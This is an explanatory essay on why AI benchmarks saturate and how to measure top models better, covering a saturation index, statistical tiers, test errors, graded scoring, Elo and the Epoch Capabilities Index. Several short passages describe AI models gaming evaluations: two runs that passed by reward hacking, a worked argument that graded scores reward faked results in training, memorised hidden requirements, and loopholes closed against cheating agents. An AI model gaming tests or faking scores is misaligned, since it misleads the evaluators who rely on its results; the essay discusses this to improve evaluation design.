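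Stagnation can end. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles on which models had similar scores until a breakthrough in model design.

Scores can level off because the models have mastered the tasks. *MMGist* (2026) reports a test of 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, in which average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. Ranking models that have mastered the tasks requires harder ones.

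Scores can also level off because the benchmark has too few tasks, or too few of the right difficulty, to measure the differences between models. METR's time horizon has this problem above 16 hours.

Broken tasks can keep every model below 100%. In *MMGist*, all 12 models failed the same 695 items, and manual checks found that 27.8% of these were defective. Fixing the defective items would raise the highest achievable score, but most of the unsolved items seem to be genuinely hard.

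These causes are easy to confuse. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined parts of 15 benchmarks that researchers considered saturated. About 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K had errors. On most of the benchmarks, wrong labels accounted for more than half of the models' failures. But researchers had also wrongly blamed the labels for some failures on sound questions. A score of 95% on a benchmark with 5% bad labels therefore doesn't prove mastery until someone has corrected the labels.

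### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top five models are bunched. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of tasks, then:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m], with m = √n

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, or roughly how far apart two equally good models would typically score by chance. S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" if S is at least 0.7 and "very high" if it is at least 0.9.

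Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of tasks, n, whereas the textbook formula for the standard error divides by n itself. Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 77% on 500 tasks. With m = √500, or about 22, the standard error is 12.3 points, R is 0.24 and S is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With m = 500, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.16 and S is 0.26, which counts as low.

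The same happens with the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as illustrations. The last column recalculates their index with the full number of tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
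| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

They chose the square root of the number of tasks because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest would rarely look saturated. This is a reasonable way to compare benchmarks of very different sizes, but it doesn't estimate the actual noise. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, it makes the standard error 4.7 times as large. If the leader scores 80%, that benchmark counts as highly saturated unless the fifth model is at least 7.6 points behind, a gap that an ordinary significance test would easily detect.

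Using the full sample size with the same labels causes the opposite problem. In the example of 80% and 77%, the benchmark would be labelled "low saturation", although the gap of 1.16 standard errors is well below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. At that threshold, S is only 0.02. The labels therefore don't correspond to a statistical test with either sample size.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% kept the same label. We can therefore trust the index to rank benchmarks by saturation, but any count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the formula. Using the full number of tasks can only lower that count, because it shrinks every benchmark's standard error.

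The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index value of 0.99 even though its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation.

### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which appear repeatedly in reports by major AI developers. They found that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high. A team of 23 researchers also recorded each benchmark's age, answer format, question writers and other properties to find out which properties predict saturation.

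Age and number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently when the researchers considered all the properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a modest trend that is not statistically significant on its own. Highly cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but not clearly so after accounting for age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of optimizing models for the same test bring their scores closer together, though the data can't establish causation.

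The correlation between benchmark size and S is partly built into the formula for S. The same three-point gap between models scoring about 80% gives an S of 0.98 on 50 tasks and 0.83 on 5,000. The advice to build larger benchmarks is sound because they measure differences more precisely, but the correlation adds little evidence for it.

Having experts write the questions seems to slow saturation somewhat. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, had stayed unsaturated for years. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so it is hard to separate the effect of who wrote the questions from the effect of age.

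Asking for free-form answers instead of offering a fixed choice made no meaningful difference to a benchmark's durability. The study has 31 benchmarks of the first kind and 28 of the second, and the two groups are of similar age, so this is one of its fairer comparisons. Multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average than English ones, which may be why they looked more durable at first.

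### Do private test sets help?

Most surprisingly, Akhtar and Reuel's slides list private test sets, whose questions are kept secret, first among the measures that do not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If none of those four had been highly saturated, a difference that large would still have arisen by chance about 6% of the time, given 29 saturated benchmarks among the 60. So even if secrecy worked perfectly, a simple comparison of counts could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. The study doesn't show whether private test sets help.

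Secrecy can also keep the answers out of the training data, although it can't stop models from mastering the tasks or make a small benchmark more precise. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models before their final rounds of training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. Leaked answers can therefore widen the gaps between models' scores for reasons other than ability, which can make a benchmark look less saturated.

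Each reported score reveals a little about a test's tasks, even if they are secret. A developer who submits many versions of a system and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck on those particular tasks. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. A private test set therefore works best if its owner also limits submissions and replaces the tasks from time to time.

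### Ten agents in one tier

The index compares only two scores. When a leaderboard publishes each agent's result on each task, researchers can test every pair of agents directly. Dong and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified and sorted the agents into tiers, groups that the benchmark can't distinguish. They went down the ranking from the top and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader.

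The significance test repeatedly shuffles the agents' names within each task and records how large the differences between agents become by chance. It considers all pairs at once because, among 45 pairs of equally good agents, a few will look different by luck. This keeps the chance of finding even one false difference at about 5%.

In September 2024, the top ten agents on the public leaderboard spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, with no significant difference between any two agents. The top ten did split into two tiers in 59% of random resamples of the tasks, but no neighbouring pair was distinguishable on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 or OSWorld-Verified. Models are easier to tell apart on two other leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that 4 of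 9 neighbouring pairs at the top of MMLU-Pro, and 11 of 40 pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, could not be distinguished.

The ten agents that tied on SWE-bench Verified still had solvable tasks left. Each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, but 91% were solved by at least one of them. An agent that solved every task its rivals solved would therefore lead by more than ten points. Some of those passes were lucky or false, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. Later models did score higher, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 95.0%, although memory of the hidden requirements may have helped. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the benchmark had stagnated.

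*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different snapshot, in which the top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks can help rank them. When two leading agents differ in score, the stronger one also solves about 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one does, so each solves few tasks that the other doesn't.

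Liu and colleagues argue that the 51 unsolved tasks are mostly hard rather than broken. Before any of these agents existed, engineers had estimated how long each task would take. They expected a third of the 51 to take more than an hour and only 14% to take less than 15 minutes, compared with 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved. But Aggarwal and Hu's audit flagged the longest tasks as unfair far more often than the shortest. Broken tasks would produce much the same pattern, so the estimates can't show whether the 51 are mostly hard or mostly broken.

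### Test errors larger than the gaps

Besides statistical noise, there is error in the tests themselves, which pass some incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write stricter tests, which reject 17.7% of the median leading agent's passing patches. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the parts of the code that each official fix affects. It then wrote incorrect patches that still passed, and further tests to catch them.

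One task concerns how Django passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the official fix first converts the password to text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. These patches fail the new test, which uses other kinds of password, such as a number. It is debatable whether the new test is fair, because Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

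Stricter tests can easily demand too much. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details of the official fix, so they loosened those tests. If those 53 tasks had kept their original tests, the share of rejected patches across the top 30 agents would fall from 19.8% to 15.2%, which is still large. With the full set of new tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

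The errors also affect some agents more than others. Dong and colleagues found that the share of rejected patches ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. After allowing for chance, the shares still typically differed by about two percentage points, equivalent to about 1.5 points of score. Neighbouring agents' scores are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

Better tests shrank the first tier among the 30 best agents from 23 agents to five, but the 18 agents that dropped out remained almost completely tied with each other. The new tests also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about eight as well. The original order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise, and the corrected order isn't much more reliable.

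### More tasks

A larger benchmark reduces the effect of luck on a score, but slowly. The uncertainty of a score falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

Luck also probably inflates the top score on a leaderboard, because among several equally good agents, the one in first place is usually the one that happened to suit the chosen tasks. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the inflation by drawing many random samples of tasks, ranking the agents on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. It then scales the result to the benchmark's full size.

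The estimated excess is 0.9 points for the two agents tied at 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the excess was more than three points. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the choice of tasks and not from training on them.

Whether a benchmark can separate two agents depends as much on the kind of task as on the number of tasks. Liu and colleagues compare agents that are next to each other in the ranking, using only the tasks on which exactly one of the two succeeds. In the top 30, a typical pair disagrees on 61 tasks, but their total scores differ by only one task. For a statistically significant lead, one agent would have to win about 39 of the 61. At the current rates of disagreement, separating a typical pair near the top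 would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. If one agent won 60% of the tasks on which they disagreed, about 900 tasks would be enough to separate one such pair.

Benchmark authors should therefore look for tasks that some leading agents pass and others fail. They have to choose these tasks without regard to which agent wins, or they would be deciding the ranking themselves.

Removing the easy tasks doesn't help distinguish the best agents. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that some of the top 20 agents solved and others didn't, the spread of the top 30 scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Yet none of the 29 neighbouring pairs became distinguishable, because the comparison between two agents already depended only on tasks where their results differed.

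### More trials

Running each task several times removes a different source of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of tasks, since another equally good set might suit a model better or worse. Prediction variance comes from differences between a model's runs on the same task. Averaging over more runs reduces only prediction variance, but that was usually the larger of the two in Wang's comparisons between pairs of models.

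HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, can detect only differences of about 11 points or more between two models scoring near 50% if the analyst treats their scores as results from separate tests. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. Also averaging each model's scores over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The averaging takes more computing time but requires no new tasks.

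More trials can't correct a bad verifier, because a weak test that accepts a faulty patch will accept the same fault in every run, and the average will converge on the wrong score. More trials also don't show how the models would do on other tasks. Someone who cares only about a particular set of tasks, such as a list of famous open problems, can ignore the data variance and needs only repeated runs.

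### Tiers instead of ranks

Tiers keep a leaderboard from showing an order that its data don't support, although they add no information about the agents. Xu and colleagues also give each agent a range of plausible ranks. Each of the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified has only about a 30% chance of coming first on a new sample of tasks, and its range runs from first to sixth.

The boundaries between tiers depend on the method used to draw them. On similar snapshots of the same leaderboard, Xu and colleagues put 13 agents in the first tier and Dong and colleagues put 23. Liu and colleagues get 8 or 19, depending on whether they correct for the number of comparisons. Leaderboard maintainers should therefore publish their method along with the tiers, and companies shouldn't advertise a place in the "top tier" without naming the method.

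Two agents in the same tier may not be equally good. Dong and colleagues' test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points, so an agent that is really three points better than another will often share its tier. Someone who runs thousands of tasks a day may find three points worth paying for, but they need a larger test on their own kind of work to detect that difference.

An overall rank can also hide large differences in how well a model does different kinds of work. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) separates uncertainty about a model's average performance from variation in its rank across tasks. More data reduces the uncertainty but not necessarily the variation. If a model is the best at database work but only the eighth best at web design, testing it on more of both will confirm that difference.

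## Scores that leave room above the human reference

When the top scores are tied, benchmark authors usually write a harder version. But if the verifier measures a quantity, such as a program's speed, they can keep the same tasks and record that quantity for each result.

### What happens when the bar goes up

Dong and colleagues compared these remedies on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that score each entry on how well it solves an optimization problem. Because the benchmark keeps these scores, the researchers could apply any threshold to the same runs afterwards.

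ALE-Bench's official score separates the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored each contest as pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the bar. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the whole top ten fell into one tier. Adding partial credit for runs below the median did not separate them, but adding credit only for the margin above it restored all three tiers. The best models therefore differed in the results that beat the human reference, which were nearly half of all runs.

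To test higher bars, they compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 later ones:

| Scoring method | Tiers in the top ten, earlier models | Tiers in the top ten, later models | Earlier models scoring zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Beat the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six bars per contest | 2 | 3 | 0% |
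| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A single bar separates models within a limited band of ability, and raising the bar only moves the band. The top ten later models still tied when each contest had its own bar, set where half the earlier models passed. According to item response theory, this happens because a bar is most informative about models with a 50% chance of passing it, which for each contest is one level of ability. Six bars cover six levels, and a continuous score works like a very large number of bars.

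On ALE-Bench, a high bar loses precision even for someone who cares only about the newest models and ignores the zeros. When Dong and colleagues ranked the later models on two random halves of the contests, the two rankings agreed less well under the winner's bar (0.66) than under the graded score (0.83).

This evidence comes mainly from one benchmark, and with 40 contests, only the finding that there are at least two tiers is robust. The researchers had to estimate the release dates of 63 later models, though the 32 with verifiable dates gave the same result. The experiment also didn't simulate the new tasks that a real new version of a benchmark would add.

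### The clipped log-ratio

The graded score for a result is:

s = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

J is the measured quantity, such as a program's speed. J_base is the baseline, such as the original program's speed, and J_ref is the reference, such as the speed an expert achieved. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. Dong and colleagues raise negative scores to 0 (the floor) and lower scores above 3 to 3 (the clip).

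The logarithm follows from two reasonable requirements. Changing the unit of measurement shouldn't change the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio J/J_base. Successive improvements should also add up. If an agent doubles a program's speed and then triples the new speed, the program is six times as fast, and the credit for six should equal the credit for two plus the credit for three, or f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x, and setting k = 1/log(J_ref/J_base) gives the reference a score of 1.

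Suppose the original program has a speed of 1 and the expert made it twice as fast:

| Speed-up | Log-ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 |

A linear score, (J − J_base)/(J_ref − J_base), would give the last program 15 points. On a benchmark of ten such tasks, an agent that makes one program 16 times faster and leaves the other nine unchanged would average 1.5, while an agent that matches the expert on all ten would average only 1. The clipped log-ratio gives the two agents 0.3 and 1. The linear score had this problem on ALE-Bench, where the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score.

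Without the floor, a program that became 1,000 times slower would score about −10 and cancel out ten tasks on which the agent matched the expert. An agent would also score higher by submitting a broken program than a slow one, since invalid results score 0.

The clip matters most when the reference barely beats the baseline, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up real software, one expert made a program only 1.001 times as fast. Without the clip, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score about 690 on this task, and the task would account for a third of the total score. With the clip, no task can add more than 3/n to the average over n tasks.

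But the clip also sets a new ceiling, so an agent gets no more credit for a speed-up of 16 than for one of 8. Dong and colleagues call the value of 3 a convention. On ALE-Bench, the clip affected only 4% of runs, and scores agreed about as well with the human contest rating when the clip was set to other values from 2 upward or removed. They recommend finding a stronger reference if many runs reach the clip, and dating each baseline and reference so that everyone knows which scale a score uses.

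### Where graded scores help

Dong and colleagues re-scored several other benchmarks in the same way. "Capped" means partial credit up to the reference and none beyond it:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

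Letting scores exceed the human reference clearly helps on ALE-Bench and helps slightly on AlgoTune, which tests speeding up numerical programs. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit for results below the expert's was more useful than room above it. The official SWE-fficiency score is continuous, but it puts all seven models in one tier because it uses a harmonic mean, which the worst results dominate. A continuous score can therefore be less informative than pass/fail if the benchmark averages it badly.

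On MLE-bench, a collection of data science competitions, graded scoring separated the top models less well than pass/fail did. Few runs beat the gold-medal reference, and extreme results on a few competitions added noise. The researchers used the linear score with the same floor and clip, because many competition metrics have no natural zero and the log-ratio is unsuitable for them. There is little reason to switch a benchmark to graded scoring if pass/fail still separates the best models.

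Many benchmarks would need new tasks before their scores could leave room above the human reference. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, only 18 compare a quantity with a threshold, as query-optimize does. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified and 30 from OSWorld-Verified. A bug fix either works or doesn't, so a benchmark author would have to restate the task around a measurable quantity, such as speed.

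The tests for 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks were changed only to print the measured quantity, and four models ran three times on each task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scoring. On the portfolio-optimization task, all their runs passed, but Opus had a median speed-up of 10.9, while the other two had 1.3, about the same as the reference solution.

The overall ranking improved much less. Graded scoring distinguished four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail. The additional pair was Opus and Gemini, whose difference was no longer significant among passing runs alone. The experiment is good evidence that pass/fail hides large differences on particular tasks, but weak evidence that graded scores would reorder the leaderboard.

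### Does an open scale pay more for cheating?

A false pass earns one point on a pass/fail task and up to three on the clipped scale. Suppose a model honestly matches the reference on 90% of tasks and cheats on the rest. Cheating raises its average score from 0.9 to 1 with pass/fail scoring, and to as much as 1.2 on the clipped scale. Without a clip, a single forged runtime close to zero could outweigh all the honest results.

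The objection is even stronger for training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, of which seven honestly match the reference, scoring 1, and one fakes a score of 3. Pass/fail grading gives all eight the same reward, so they provide no training signal in the simplest form of GRPO. Graded scores average 1.25, which puts the fake 1.75 above the average and each honest attempt 0.25 below it, so training pushes the model toward faking scores.

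Dong and colleagues reply that the measured quantity helps reveal cheating. In their experiment, two GPT-5.3-Codex runs passed by reward hacking, and both stood out in the printed numbers.

But two runs are little evidence, and this check catches only cheating that produces extreme scores. A faked 20% improvement would look ordinary, while an honest breakthrough also stands out, as Opus's speed-up did. Extreme scores help decide which runs to inspect first, but they don't show which models cheated. An open scale therefore needs a better verifier than a pass/fail benchmark does. Better protection comes from a separate "gate" that strictly tests whether the result is valid and sets the score to zero if it fails. Dong and colleagues include one in their design and accept that models can game a graded score.

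### Cost on its own axis

Pass/fail scores also leave out how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a run used and what it cost. Token counts are available for six of the tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and their median use per run differed by a factor of 7.3. For the four with list prices, the median cost ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. The agent with the lowest cost per run used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices alone don't show which agent is cheaper.

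Combining quality and cost into one number requires someone to decide how much extra quality justifies doubling the cost. When Dong and colleagues varied this exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 on ALE-Bench, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models swapped order. The combined score mostly ranked the models by cost, and for the later models its correlation with the human contest rating was −0.35.

They therefore report quality and cost separately, along with the Pareto front, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. If one agent scores 1.5 at $1 per run and another scores 1.6 at $10, both are on the front, and the buyer decides whether the extra 0.1 is worth $9 more per run. A buyer has no reason to choose an agent that scores 1.4 at $2, because the first agent scores higher and costs less.

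Recent top-scoring models show why the second axis is necessary. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine test suites. That is cheap for a task that would take an expert a week but expensive for routine work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers the same model at 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. Since users can trade money for time, a benchmark should list both.

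### Head-to-head ratings

If a task has no natural quantity, evaluators can show a judge two results and ask which is better. A rating program then turns many such comparisons into a scale. The best-known system is Elo, from chess, in which the expected share of wins for model A against model B is:

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. The formula has the same form as the one used in item response theory, with a rival model in place of the task. The scale has no fixed top, because a better model can always beat the current leader.

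The AA-3D leaderboard compares models on 55 tasks that involve building interactive 3D scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on November 10, 2026, with 1,271 points and a 95% confidence interval of 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,202. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet means it would win about 60% of their comparisons, while the two-point gap between Sonnet and Opus means a nearly even split.

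Ratings measure how reliably one model wins but not how large its advantage is. If agent A's programs are always 1% faster than agent B's, it wins every comparison, just as it would if they were ten times faster. The log-ratio for a 1% speedup would be close to zero. Ratings also don't show whether the results are good enough to use, because models that all build terrible scenes can still be ranked clearly.

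Head-to-head ratings also depend on who judges. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 matches or beats Opus 5.5 on most of the tests in Anthropic's announcement, but Opus stays ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two Elo rankings in which a judge evaluates finished documents and other work products. Opus may be better at such work, or its style may suit the judge, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Such ratings are therefore most useful when the task is subjective, no better measure exists, and the judges resemble the intended audience.

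### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to extend a scale is to connect many benchmarks, so that a harder one takes over when an easier one saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped write, though Epoch AI runs the index independently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

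expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, applied to an entire benchmark instead of a single task. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is the benchmark's discrimination.

Models tested on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks to each other. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 90% on the old benchmark has a capability of about 152. If it scores 20% on the new one, the new benchmark's difficulty must be about 166. Another model that scores 50% on the new benchmark then has a capability of about 166, even if it was never tested on the old one. The actual index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and gives each model a 90% interval.

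Benchmarks differ considerably in how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI better separates models near that difficulty, but it saturates sooner. The index has no upper limit, but it still needs benchmarks that can distinguish the most capable models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

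The units are arbitrary, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The November 11 issue of the same newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that OpenAI's newer model then joined it at the top.

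Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 14-point gain would take a model from 50% to 80%. The steady rise in the highest score is compatible with the exponential growth of METR's time horizons, because the logarithm of a horizon that doubles at regular intervals rises in a straight line.

The index can't always separate the best models either. In Epoch AI's figures for summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of that score. Fable 5's interval spans more than five months of progress at the current rate, so the order of these four models means little.

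### What the index inherits

Combining benchmarks reduces errors specific to one benchmark, but the index still depends on the quality of its components. Suppose a fair solver can score at most 84% on one component because the rest of its tasks are faulty, as OpenAI's audit suggested for SWE-bench Verified. If the slope is 0.1, a score of 84% puts a model about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Another model that has memorized the hidden requirements and scores 95% appears to be 29 points above it. On this benchmark alone, the gap due to memorization would look like almost a year of progress. Forty other benchmarks dilute the error, unless models have memorized parts of those too.

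Faulty benchmarks are common enough to make this a practical concern. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, called three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores on a separate cybersecurity version of the index are based on only a few tests.

The index also can't recover information that its components discard, such as how far a program exceeded the bar.

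A single score also can't show what a model is good at. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 on the separate mathematics index, but its 164 on the software index was three points behind Fable. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for its work. Astra's overall score was 169 in the October newsletter, so anyone comparing two models should use scores from the same edition.

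Adding more benchmarks of the same kind can't remove a bias they share. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The best models were strongest at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and weakest at work that required broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. When Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, neither met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although they had the two highest scores on its index.

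## Building tasks that strong models cannot yet finish

An index like Epoch AI's can track the best models only if someone keeps making benchmarks that those models fail. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that this is still possible if benchmark designers give up at least one feature of the classic format. They can add images, make the tasks much longer, accept results that are hard to grade, or pose problems that human experts can't solve. All of these options cost more than writing another set of exam questions, and they create new ways for a task to go wrong.

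### Images and space

Adding images is the easiest change, because the tasks can stay short and easy to grade. Epoch AI's team laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave models the assembly manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right. In informal trials, people needed well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in about a week.

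Such a benchmark may not last long. Epoch AI's other examples included ARC-AGI, whose third version consists of small interactive games. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch AI podcast that developers had somewhat optimized their models for ARC-AGI. He said a test of general reasoning should stay fairly secret and obscure.

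Missing information can also be hard to notice in a task that uses images. If a photograph doesn't show which of two screws is longer, a model can't match them to the manual by reasoning, and its failure will look like poor spatial reasoning. The task author should therefore have a person do the task from the same photograph, not from the parts on the floor. It is also worth running the models without the photograph, because if their scores barely drop, they are guessing from the usual order of assembly.

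### Longer projects

The first tests of long tasks filled a model's input with data, much of it artificial, and asked questions about it. Epoch AI suspects that tests of this kind will soon be too easy for strong models, because Claude Mythos reached 80% on one where earlier models had scored below 40%. Large software projects leave more room to increase the difficulty. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, built with METR, in which agents must rewrite 25 existing programs from scratch.

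The agent gets the documentation, some sample tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It must write a version that produces exactly the same output on every test, including hidden ones. This setup removes most of the usual vagueness about what the program should do. If the documentation doesn't explain how the program treats an empty file, the agent can run the original on one to find out.

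The designers also closed the obvious loopholes. Epoch AI explains that the verifier runs the agent's code where the original program is absent, so the agent can't simply call it. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a lookup table of expected outputs would fail. When the designers told agents to cheat, all of them failed. Contamination is harder to rule out because the target programs are mostly public. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some that they had apparently memorized, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the results.

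When MirrorCode launched, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% (Import AI, 2026). Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. But the best rebuilds of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as passes on MirrorCode, which requires 100%.

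The current leaderboard requires 90 runs per model, each lasting up to seven days. If every run cost as much as gotree's, the total would be about $22,600 per model. The largest tasks cost far more, and the 19-day run in The Decoder's headline cost $2,600.

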